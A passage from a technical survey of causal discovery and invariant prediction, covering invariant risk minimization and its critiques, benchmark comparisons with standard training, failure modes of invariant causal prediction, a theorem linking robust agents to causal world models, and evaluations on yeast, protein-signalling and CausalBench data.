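These methods need predictors that could plausibly be causes, which pixels are not. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of its training pictures show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so it can do well by classifying the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Standard training, or *empirical risk minimization*, minimises the average error on the pooled data, which does not discourage this shortcut.

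If the share of cows on grass differs between two countries, the pictures contain a clue that pooling discards. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) uses it by learning a representation Φ of the picture, and a classifier w that works on this representation. It solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. A representation that includes the background violates the condition, because the best way to use the background differs between the countries. Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM allows the noise variance of Y to change, since this doesn't affect the best prediction.

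The condition is hard to impose because checking it means solving a separate optimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore fixes w as the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the predictions are too small or too large in magnitude there, and a penalty increases the model's loss.

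Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

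| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| standard training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 performed almost as well as the model that never saw the colours. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment, which gave it an advantage.

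Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear representations, invariance across enough training environments implies invariance across all environments, provided the training environments differ sufficiently. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, about d − r + d/r training environments are enough, or seven for d = 10 and r = 5. They tried to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations but couldn't.

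### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the IRM objective succeeds. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, the *environmental* features, have a relation that varies. When the observed data are a linear function of the hidden features, the best solution to the IRM objective ignores the environmental features only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower training error.

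Suppose two environmental features have the same noise variance everywhere. In environment A, only the first is related to the label. In environment B, only the second is, and just as strongly. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both. IRM will therefore use the sum, and will fail in a new environment where both features' relations to the label are reversed. Adding a third training environment where both features are related to the label as strongly as before would show that the sum is also unstable, because its relation to the label would be twice as strong there.

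Pictures may have hundreds of environmental features, but few datasets have that many environments. The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. In high dimensions it ignores them on almost all of the training data, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In an environment sufficiently far from the training environments, it makes the same predictions as a model from standard training on nearly every input. If the environmental features' relations to the label are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time, apart from a correction that is usually negligible.

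The construction proves that the objective can't exclude such predictors, but not that a network trained in the usual way would learn one. The linear result is more worrying in practice, because there the bad solution has the best score.

### A penalty that misses some instability

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding more environments doesn't fix. They reduced the coloured digits to two features, X₁ for shape and X₂ for colour, with each variable equal to either 1 or −1. The shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time. The colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 75 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment. They calculated the loss, half the mean squared error, assuming unlimited data.

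| Method | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier w | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear w | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full version of IRM uses only the shape and is stable. The linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, relies on colour even more than standard training does and performs worse in the test environment.

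This happens because the derivative in the penalty depends only on whether the predictions are too large or too small on average. The linear version predicts 0.96 when both clues point to a label of 1, and 0.29 when the shape points to 1 and the colour to −1. In the first training environment, the correct values are about 0.95 and 0.38. The predictor is overconfident when the clues agree and underconfident when they conflict, and the two errors cancel. They cancel in every environment of this kind, however reliable the colour is. Adding training environments makes no difference as long as the colour matches the label in more than 72 per cent of cases in each.

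When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1 did about as well as standard training, whereas it did much better in the original version of the task. Exact invariance is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. In another two-clue example, after changes of at most 0.005, as sampling error might cause, the solution for the linear version was to always predict 0. A finite λ reduces this problem, but nobody had a principled way to choose its value.

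Part of this criticism supports the original idea. The full version of IRM gave the right answer in the example. Kamath and colleagues also prove that if the inputs are discrete and the environments vary smoothly in a suitable sense, two environments are almost always enough to find all the invariant predictors. They also report a 2021 argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can improve on standard training only when the inputs in different environments overlap substantially. The overlap matters because we can compare how a picture relates to its label in two countries only if similar pictures occur in both.

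### Benchmarks

In *DomainBed*, a large benchmark for image classification, standard training did as well as the alternatives. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, compared nine methods on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), training 45,900 networks. They trained each network on all but one of a dataset's environments and tested it on pictures from the one left out. In the PACS dataset, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

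| Test | How they chose the settings | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of seven datasets | accuracy in training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| average of seven datasets | accuracy in test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| coloured digits | accuracy in training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| coloured digits | accuracy in test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method's average accuracy exceeded that of standard training by more than one percentage point. On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage depended on choosing its settings with data from the test environment, which nobody has in a real application. Choosing them by accuracy in the training environments favours models that use colour, because colour improves accuracy there.

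Standard training has remained hard to beat. According to *ERM++* (2023), better tuning alone made it outperform the leading specialised methods of the time. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 83.8 per cent for standard training, 81.1 for IRM, and 85.5 and 86.4 for two newer methods. The newer methods' gains are modest, given that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had obtained 85.7 per cent with standard training.

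The main defence of invariance is that these datasets don't test for it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that in six of the seven, changing the environment changes the pictures but probably not the relation between picture and label, since a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". Arjovsky and colleagues had made a similar point before the benchmark existed. When people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label, so the relation between the two is usually stable and standard training should do well. They expected invariance to help more when the label has another origin, as when a model predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray.

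Tables of social and medical data are a fairer test, because researchers can judge which columns are causes. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used all the features with models that used only the likely causes of the outcome, on 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. The models with all the features were more accurate in new environments in every task. The drop in accuracy from the original environment to the new one was also no smaller for the causal models.

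Salaudeen and colleagues replied in 2025 that many such benchmarks may lack the shifts needed to test stability. If a non-causal feature is about as informative in the new environment as in the old one, a model that ignores it only loses information. The test has to include environments where the feature's relation to the outcome reverses, or weakens enough that relying on it makes predictions worse. In the chain at the start of this section, for example, using X₂ halves the error until somebody intervenes on X₂.

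Both sides can be right. Nastl and Hardt's result is strong evidence for using all the features when the expected differences between places and groups are similar to those in their data. It provides little evidence about shifts that reverse a relation, such as when a hospital changes which patients it tests.

*CAFE* (2026), which uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features, reports a more favourable result on Folktables, a collection of American census data. Its models kept 91 to 95 per cent of their performance when applied to Texas or Ohio instead of California, or to 2018 instead of 2014. A rival method that built features from correlations did worse than using the raw data in two of the three shifts. But *CAFE* doesn't restrict the model to causes, so this result doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt.

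### When some data from the new environment are available

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why standard training often performs best on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict poorly in the environment where the model will be used. A researcher who faces only one new environment, and already has a few labelled cases from it, doesn't need protection against every possible environment.

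Causal knowledge can help when a model has to move to a new population with few cases to learn from. Suppose a model for predicting skin cancer is moved to a population with different skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears. Doctors know the causal graph but not whether a second symptom changes too. This leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The researcher can train both on plentiful data from the old population and use the few new cases to choose between them, which takes far fewer cases than training a model from scratch.

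For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases needed for this choice grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two candidates' squared errors in the new population. For Δ = 0.01, this is on the order of 100 cases, while ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 10,000. The 1/Δ rate assumes enough data from the old population and limited differences between the two populations' features. With substantially fewer new cases, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate, even with unlimited data from the old population.

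Causal knowledge helps most when mechanism shifts are large, because the candidates' errors then differ more. This fits the benchmark results, where shifts in the relevant relations may be small. A researcher can include causal predictors among the candidates and use the new data to choose, without deciding in advance whether causal predictors generalise better.

### Agents that adapt to every shift

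All the predictors discussed so far are fixed after training. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied systems that can adapt their behaviour to each new environment. They proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

They represent an agent as a map from descriptions of shifts to policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts this definition and gives the example of an agent that answers questions about the weather. If a shift makes the wind measurements unreliable, a capable agent stops repeating the reported value and infers the wind from other measurements or from how common wind is.

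The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under all interventions on single variables and all random mixtures of them.
- The best decision must not be the same in every environment.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward.

The result then holds for almost all values of the environment's parameters. An optimal agent's decisions reveal the exact graph and probabilities for all the variables that affect its reward, while those of a slightly suboptimal agent reveal an approximation.

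An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose X causes Y, and Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0. The agent earns a reward for guessing Y correctly. It guesses 1 if told that somebody will set X to 1, and 0 if told that somebody will set X to 0, so X must affect Y. Now suppose the agent is told that somebody will set X to 1 with probability q and will otherwise set Y to 0. The probability that Y = 1 is then 0.9q, so an optimal agent guesses 1 only if q is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. By varying q to find where the guess changes, we can calculate the 0.9 without seeing data on X and Y.

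The theorem is compatible with the benchmark results because its conditions are much stronger than those the benchmarks test. A fixed model of Y given its parents can be stable without any information about what causes the parents. The agent in the theorem has to respond correctly to interventions on every relevant variable and know which intervention has occurred. Success in a few new environments would not meet these conditions. The theorem also shows only that an observer can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices, not that the agent stores it in any recognisable form.

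Later work relaxes or changes the conditions. The condition that decisions don't affect the relevant variables excludes most planning problems, where decisions are meant to affect the world. A follow-up paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, addresses the case where decisions do affect these variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, instead of one goal in many environments. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) considers agents that don't know which shift has occurred and has them track the probability of each one as they act.

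Some experimental evidence also links learning causal mechanisms to adapting to shifts. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) trained models on recordings of several agents acting under soft interventions. Stronger interventions in the training data helped the models recover the causal mechanisms and predict more accurately in shifted environments.

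## Which assumptions can fail, and would the data show it?

Every method described so far requires some features of a system to stay fixed across environments and others to change. The table compares the main methods, where d is the number of variables. The last row is a result from *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) on linear systems whose causal variables are hidden. This result does not require interventions on single variables, and it allows every hidden mechanism to differ between environments.

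| Method | Must stay fixed | Must change | Environments | Hidden confounders | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known single shifts (Tian and Pearl) | all mechanisms but one at each step | one known mechanism at a time | one more than the number of shifts | no | equivalence class and parents of each shifted variable |
| IGSP and UT-IGSP | mechanisms of non-targets | mechanisms of targets | two or more, one observational | no | interventional equivalence class |
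| Joint Causal Inference (Mooij and colleagues) | one model for system and context | context variables | two or more | yes, with a suitable algorithm | features common to all graphs that fit |
| Mechanism Shift Score | some mechanisms in each pair of environments | other mechanisms, independently | more for larger equivalence classes | no | whole graph |
| Causal de Finetti | arrows | every mechanism, independently | thousands in simulations | no | whole graph |
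| Invariant causal prediction (Peters and colleagues) | mechanism of Y | predictors of Y | two can be enough | only if they never shift and are unrelated to Y's observed parents | some or all parents of Y |
| backShift | coefficients and confounding | every noise variance, in different proportions | three | yes, if constant | all coefficients, even with feedback |
| MCD (Montagna and Locatello) | all functions | every noise distribution | three | no | graph and counterfactuals |
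| CD-NOD | arrows | mechanisms, over time or between datasets | one long series or several datasets | only if fixed at each moment | graph, sometimes only in part |
| Hard interventions on hidden variables | mixing function | each hidden variable in turn | d + 1 to 2d + 1 | no | hidden variables and their graph |
| *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* | linear mixing and arrows | every hidden mechanism | d | no | hidden graph, with some variables blended |

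Montagna and Locatello point out that CD-NOD and the Mechanism Shift Score do not restrict the functions relating causes to effects. These methods are therefore guaranteed to recover the whole graph only as the number of environments grows without limit.

### An exact copy of a hidden cause

Hot weather raises ice-cream sales, Y. Suppose a dataset from two cities records the reading of a thermometer, X, but not the temperature, H. The thermometer is perfectly accurate, so X always equals H, and the temperature varies more in the second city. The overall distribution of sales differs between the cities, so the empty set fails the invariance test. The distribution of sales given the reading is the same in both cities, so {X} passes. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) therefore wrongly identifies the thermometer reading as a cause of sales, and more data would not correct the error.

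Peters and colleagues allow Y to have hidden causes, but only if no environment shifts them and they are unrelated to Y's observed parents. Here Y is sales, and its hidden cause, temperature, differs between cities. Y has no observed parents, so the empty set should have passed. ICP's weaker guarantee, that the output contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, also fails because it requires faithfulness. City and sales are independent given the reading, but the graph doesn't imply this independence, because the path from city through temperature to sales is open.

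No method in the table could do better with these data, because a model in which X causes Y produces the same distributions in both cities. Joint Causal Inference allows hidden confounders but relies on the same conditional independence, and backShift allows them only if they stay constant.

An environment that disturbs X alone, such as a city with faulty thermometers, would help. The set {X} would then fail the invariance test as well, and ICP would return no causes. If researchers know that the intervention was on X, Tian and Pearl's comparison of marginals also gives the right answer, because sales do not change. Li and Goeman's version of ICP would still be wrong, because it reports every predictor when all sets fail.

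Few copies are exact, and an inexact copy makes the slopes differ between the two cities. Suppose Y equals H plus noise with variance 1, and H has variance 1 in the first city and 4 in the second. The last column shows how many observations per city are needed to detect the difference in slopes 80 per cent of the time, at the 5 per cent level.

| Variance of the error in X | Slope of Y on X, city 1 | Slope of Y on X, city 2 | Observations needed per city |
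|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.998 | about 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | about 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | about 190 |

When the variables are proteins or survey answers, researchers may not know that one of them is only a marker for something they did not measure. The mistake is easier to avoid with a thermometer, which clearly does not cause ice-cream sales.

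### Can mechanisms change separately?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems are modular in general. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she gives the example of a carburettor, where several causal relations depend on the shape of the same chamber. Reshaping the chamber to alter one relation therefore alters the others too.

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended modularity in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999). On their view, equations represent a system's causes correctly only if each describes a distinct mechanism, and distinct mechanisms can be disrupted separately. If two equations can only change together, the model needs revising, for example by including the chamber's shape as a variable.

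This defence makes modularity part of the definition of a correct model, but a researcher can't use it to determine whether the recorded variables allow such a model. If carburettors from two factories differ in shape and nobody recorded the shape, several mechanisms will shift at once. ICP is less vulnerable to this problem than methods that infer whole graphs, because it only requires the mechanism of Y to stay fixed. Peters and colleagues note that even the arrows among the predictors may change.

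### Systems that have settled

Feedback creates a different problem. Suppose 6 litres of water a minute flow into a bath, and the outflow in litres per minute is 0.2 times the depth in centimetres. The depth settles at 30 cm, where outflow equals inflow. If someone widens the drain so that the factor becomes 0.3, the outflow jumps to 9 litres a minute, and the depth falls until it settles at 20 cm, where the outflow is 6 litres a minute again.

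Now suppose the data come from many baths with slightly different drains, each measured after the water level has settled. If the environments differ in inflow, the distribution of outflow changes but the distribution of depth given outflow does not. If they differ in their drains, the distribution of depth given outflow changes but the distribution of outflow does not. Both patterns fit the graph outflow → depth, so a method that looks for stable mechanisms will choose that direction. Yet if someone tops up the bath to keep the depth at 40 cm, the outflow rises to 8 litres a minute, whereas under that graph changing the depth would have no effect on outflow.

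Denver Dash described the general problem in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005). Intervening on a model of the settled system can give a different answer from the correct one, which comes from intervening on the original system and then letting it settle.

A wider drain raises the outflow directly and lowers it by reducing the depth, and feedback makes these effects cancel exactly. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellations are unlikely coincidences, therefore does not apply here. Measurements taken while the bath was settling would show the outflow jump temporarily to 9 litres a minute, but data from settled baths would not.

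### Splitting one dataset into environments

Researchers can split one dataset into environments on a variable U, as Peters and colleagues did in the study of school pupils, provided that Y does not affect U, directly or indirectly. This works because, in a causal model without hidden confounders, a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For any rule that sorts cases into groups by U,

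P(y | parents of Y) = P(y | parents of Y, group)

so the true parents of Y still pass. Distance to a college qualified in that study because it came before the degree. However, if ambitious families moved closer to colleges and the data did not record ambition, the equation could fail.

ICP's guarantee still holds when environments are merged, but merging can cause ICP to find fewer causes. Researchers who try several groupings and combine the results have to adjust the significance level for the extra tests.

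Splitting the data into environments by an effect of Y can reverse the inferred causal direction. Suppose infection causes fever, and fever makes people more likely to visit a clinic. Of 1,000 people, 200 are infected. Fever occurs in 80 per cent of the infected and 10 per cent of the others. Half of the people with fever go to the clinic, as do 10 per cent of those without.

| | At the clinic | At home |
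|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 196 | 804 |
| Share infected | 43% | 14% |
| Share infected, among people with fever | 67% | 67% |
| Share infected, among people without fever | 5% | 5% |

If a researcher treats the clinic and home as environments and looks for the causes of infection, the empty set fails the invariance test and {fever} passes, so ICP returns fever as a cause of infection. The same table could arise if fever did cause infection, so the researcher has to know how people came to be in each group.

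### Selection into the data

Even with suitable environments, the way cases enter the data can make a variable look like a cause when it isn't one. Suppose diseases A and B occur independently. B affects 10 per cent of people in each of two cities, while A affects 10 per cent in the first city and 40 per cent in the second. The data come from hospitals that admit everyone with at least one of the diseases.

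Among patients with A, 10 per cent have B in both cities. All patients without A have B, because otherwise they would not be in hospital. But the overall share of patients with B is 53 per cent in the first city and 22 per cent in the second. So the empty set fails the invariance test, {A} passes, and ICP returns A as a cause of B, with an apparently protective effect.

P(B | A) is invariant here because both hospitals have the same admission rule. If the rules differed, P(B | A) would usually differ too, and with enough data ICP would report no causes. Invariance tests can therefore miss a selection effect that is the same in every environment. Montagna and Locatello assume that there is no selection bias.

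### Why passing an invariance test is weak evidence

The examples so far used exact distributions, but with real data researchers have to test for invariance. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of conditional independence can be both generally valid and powerful when the variables are continuous. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which two variables are independent given a third, it also detects dependence at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent given the third.

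The proof encodes one variable in the distant digits of another, and the same idea applies to environments. Suppose P(Y | X) differs between environments 1 and 2. A second system could produce almost the same data, except that the twentieth decimal of X is always even in environment 1 and always odd in environment 2. P(Y | X) is invariant in this second system because the same rule gives the distribution of Y in both environments, with the twentieth decimal of X determining which mechanism applies. But a test that detects the change in the first system will give a false alarm in the second, because the data are practically the same.

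Such a system is absurd, and assuming, for example, that P(Y | X) varies smoothly with X would rule it out. The theorem shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. The theorem does not apply to comparisons of marginal distributions, for which generally valid tests exist. It also does not apply if X has only a few possible values, because one can then test each value separately. But ten predictors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and most datasets would have no observations for most of them.

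Shah and Peters propose a test that depends on how well one can predict the variables. To check whether Y is independent of the environment given X, one predicts both Y and the environment from X, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each case to get Rᵢ. The test statistic is

T = √n × (mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ)

T approximately follows a standard normal distribution if Y is independent of the environment given X and the predictions are accurate enough. Roughly, the product of the predictions' mean squared distances from the best possible predictions has to shrink faster than 1/n.

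The test detects only changes that make the average product non-zero. For example, it misses a change in the slope of Y on X from 1 in one environment to −1 in another if the environments are equally large and X has the same distribution in both, symmetric around zero. The average product is then zero.

Other tests reject too often. ICP's faster test, for example, compares residual variance across environments. Suppose Y = X·N, where N is independent noise with variance 1, and the variance of X rises from 1 to 4. The residual variance also rises from 1 to 4, so the test rejects the true parent even though P(Y | X) has not changed.

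ICP bases its claims on rejections, so if wrong sets of variables pass its test, it only reports fewer causes. Wrongly rejecting the true parents, however, can lead to a false claim. Methods that delete arrows or count unchanged mechanisms instead treat a failure to reject as a finding, so they can go wrong whenever a test misses a real change. Ni notes that guarantees for finite samples often require the relevant associations to exceed some minimum strength.

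### Which failures the data can reveal

The data can reveal some failures. If no set of predictors passes the invariance test, at least one of ICP's assumptions is wrong, but the result doesn't show whether the mechanism of Y changed, a hidden confounder shifted, or the relation was nonlinear. Repeated shifts of the same mechanisms together can also indicate a problem, because a hidden variable can cause them.

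Montagna and Locatello's theorem requires every noise term to shift, an assumption they acknowledge can be strong for large graphs. They write that violations can be detected from the data, but their appendix does not provide a test. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, a check follows from Montagna's equation

H⁰ − Hᵉ = Jᵀ Ωᵉ J.

In this case, the left-hand side is the change in the inverse covariance matrix of the observed variables. If a noise term has the same variance in both environments, its entry in Ωᵉ is zero, and so is the determinant of the whole matrix. The table shows this for X₂ = 2X₁ + U₂, where both noise variances are 1 in the base environment.

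| Noise variances in environment e | Change in the inverse covariance matrix | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | [[−3.5, 1.5], [1.5, −0.75]] | 0.375 |
| 2 and 1 | [[−0.5, 0], [0, 0]] | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | [[−3, 1.5], [1.5, −0.75]] | 0 |

With more variables, the rank of the matrix equals the number of noise terms whose variance changed, and one can calculate it without knowing the graph. In a finite sample the determinant is rarely exactly zero, so a weak shift is hard to distinguish from none.

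Part of the check still works for other noise distributions and nonlinear functions. If a variable has no children and its noise does not shift, the difference in its scores is zero everywhere. If it has children, their noise also enters the difference and can hide the fact that the variable's own noise did not shift. Montagna and Locatello leave open which parts of the graph remain identifiable when only some noise terms shift.

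Simulations provide some evidence on how sensitive these methods are to other violations. Some of the random functions in Montagna and Locatello's experiments were not invertible, so their accuracy figures include some violations of the invertibility assumption. Montagna also tried non-Gaussian noise and thought the results supported a more general theorem. Montagna and Locatello did not simulate hidden confounders, although they call the assumption that there are none a significant restriction.

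## How well do the methods do on real systems with known answers?

In a simulation, researchers know the causal graph because they chose it. For a real system, they have to check a method's results against other evidence, such as held-out experiments, the biological literature, or a builder's knowledge of how a machine works. None of these gives a complete answer, and the methods do much worse on most of them than in simulations.

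### Yeast gene deletions

In 2014, Kemmeren and colleagues published measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of wild-type (ordinary) yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues used these data to test invariant causal prediction (ICP). If ICP reports gene A as a cause of gene B, and one of the strains lacks A, the activity of B in that strain shows whether deleting A affected B.

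The check is fair only if ICP was run without data from that strain, so Peters and colleagues divided the strains into three groups. To look for effects of the genes deleted in one group, they used the wild-type samples as one environment and the strains from the other two groups as the second. They also dropped any strain that lacked the response gene, because ICP assumes no interventions on the response variable.

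A prediction that gene A affects gene B counted as correct if the activity of B without A fell below the 1st or above the 99th percentile of its wild-type values. The deletion also had to show up in the measured activity of A, which it did not in 38 strains. About 9.2 per cent of gene pairs meet these criteria, so random guesses are right about that often. Some of these pairs meet the criteria only because of noise. If measurements of the deletion strains vary as much as those of wild-type yeast, B would fall outside the range about 2 per cent of the time even when the deletion had no effect on it, which would account for roughly a fifth of the supposed effects.

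ICP cannot test every subset of the 6,169 predictors. For each response gene, Peters and colleagues used boosting, a standard regression method, to pick ten candidates and tested sets of up to three of them. They kept only results with a single cause, and made no prediction where even the best set fitted poorly. At a strict significance level, this left eight predictions they could check. The rival methods have no significance level, so the table gives their eight highest-ranked pairs. IDA, one of the rivals, estimates effects from an equivalence class of graphs.

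| Method | Data | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, faster test | wild-type and deletions | 6 |
| ICP, slower test | wild-type and deletions | 6 |
| IDA with graphs from GIES | wild-type and deletions | 2 |
| IDA with graphs from PC | wild-type only | 2 |
| strongest correlations | wild-type and deletions | 2 |
| strongest correlations | wild-type only | 1 |

Eight random guesses would include 0.7 correct ones on average. If the guesses are independent, six or more would be correct by luck in about one of every 70,000 sets of eight, while two correct guesses could plausibly be luck.

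The hit rate depends on the settings. With another regression method for picking candidates, the faster test got 5 of its 8 predictions right. With a looser requirement on fit, it made more predictions and got 9 of 21 or 8 of 17 right. These rates are all far above 9.2 per cent, but they suggest that "three-quarters correct" is too precise.

Two wrong predictions are also more than the theory would lead us to expect. Peters and colleagues set the significance level so that, if ICP's assumptions held, the chance of even one false cause in the whole analysis would be at most 1 per cent. They suggest that the first step may have discarded a true cause, which then acts like a hidden variable, or that a deletion may have altered other parts of the network. They also suggest that a prediction may have been right but the single measurement used to check it was misleading.

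The test is a poor measure of how many direct effects ICP misses. More than 800,000 pairs meet the criterion for an effect, and ICP found six of them. Most of the others are probably indirect effects, which ICP isn't designed to report, but the check cannot distinguish them from direct ones. The set of known answers also depends on the cut-off. *Causal Learning via Manifold Regularization* uses samples of 50 genes from the same yeast experiments, and defines an effect by how much a gene's activity changes relative to its normal variation.

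### Protein signalling in immune cells

The immune-cell data that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005 cover 11 proteins under several chemical treatments. Researchers usually compare a method's results with the paper's 17-arrow network. Sachs and colleagues used an algorithm to learn this network from the same data, although they also compared it with what biologists believed. A newer method may therefore agree with the network only because both algorithms responded to the same patterns.

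*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* applies the Mechanism Shift Score to nine of the conditions, with about 700 to 900 cells in each. Perry and colleagues took the adjacencies from the accepted network and used the score only to choose the directions, so their analysis doesn't test whether the method can find the right edges. A single graph had the lowest score, and at least 12 of its 17 arrows point the same way as in the accepted network. If each direction were chosen by a coin flip, 12 or more would match about 7 per cent of the time, so this is only modest evidence. It is weaker still because the directions in a graph are not independent of one another, as that calculation assumes.

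Eaton and Murphy (2007) analysed the same data with a Bayesian method that treats the intervention targets as uncertain, and Mooij and colleagues used Joint Causal Inference. The table, based on Perry and colleagues' report, shows three arrows on which the analyses differ.

| Arrow | Accepted network | Eaton and Murphy | Joint Causal Inference | Mechanism Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mek → Erk | yes | no | no | yes |
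| Mek → Raf | no, reversed | yes | yes | yes |
| P38 → PKA | no, reversed | no | no | yes |

Mek → Erk is a well-known connection, and Sachs and colleagues cited it as evidence that their method worked. Ramsey and Andrews missed it when they analysed the same data, and thought that pooling the conditions might have weakened the signal. The Mechanism Shift Score may have found the arrow because it compares conditions in pairs.

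The arrow between Raf and Mek is harder to score. The accepted network has Raf → Mek, but all the newer analyses in the table find Mek → Raf, as do Ramsey and Andrews. Mooij and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in the accepted network. If they are right, methods that find Mek → Raf are marked wrong for a correct answer. P38 → PKA is more likely to be a real mistake, since no other analysis supports it.

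Feedback is another reason to doubt the accepted network. Biologists think that the molecules PIP2 and PIP3 influence each other, but an acyclic graph can contain only one of the two arrows. The accepted network has PIP3 → PIP2 and the Mechanism Shift Score gives PIP2 → PIP3, so each has one of the two arrows. Published analyses also differ on the directions of the arrows among the proteins PKA, PKC and P38, which are all adjacent to one another.

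There may not be one correct network for all cells. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* found that chemically inhibiting a protein has different effects in cells with different biological backgrounds. *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data* applied causal discovery to a larger collection of immune-cell data. Its predictions were reproducible across two independent studies but often disagreed with KEGG, a standard set of pathway databases. Reproducibility rules out chance as the main explanation for the predictions, but a hidden confounder present in both studies would produce the same wrong arrow in each.

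### CausalBench

Gene-suppression experiments on single cells provide far more interventions. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) builds a benchmark from two such experiments on human cell lines, which suppressed 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. Each dataset contains about 163,000 cells, including roughly 11,000 in which no gene was suppressed. Methods learn from 80 per cent of the cells and are scored on the remaining 20 per cent.

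Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark uses two substitutes. One is a set of biological databases of interactions between genes or their proteins. The other is the held-out cells, from which the benchmark calculates two numbers. The first is how far the distribution of B's activity shifts when A is suppressed, averaged over all predicted arrows A → B. The second, the *false omission rate*, covers pairs with no directed path from A to B in the predicted graph. It is the share of these pairs in which B changes significantly when A is suppressed. A method that predicts only a few strong effects will have a large average shift but will miss many real effects, so both numbers are needed to judge it.

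| Method | Uses interventions | K562: distance | K562: omission rate | RPE1: distance | RPE1: omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | no | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.133 |
| GIES | yes | 0.155 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| DCDI, Gaussian version | yes | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.188 | 0.135 |
| sorting by variance | no | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.114 |
| GRNBoost | no | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

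GIES used the interventions but did no better overall than GES. DCDI found the strongest effects but missed about as many effects as the other methods. Sorting the variables by variance and then running regressions came third on K562 and first on RPE1 in the combined ranking. Reisach and colleagues had proposed this method as a warning about simulated data. GRNBoost, which uses decision trees to predict each gene from all the others and has no basis in causal theory, tied for first on K562 and for second on RPE1.

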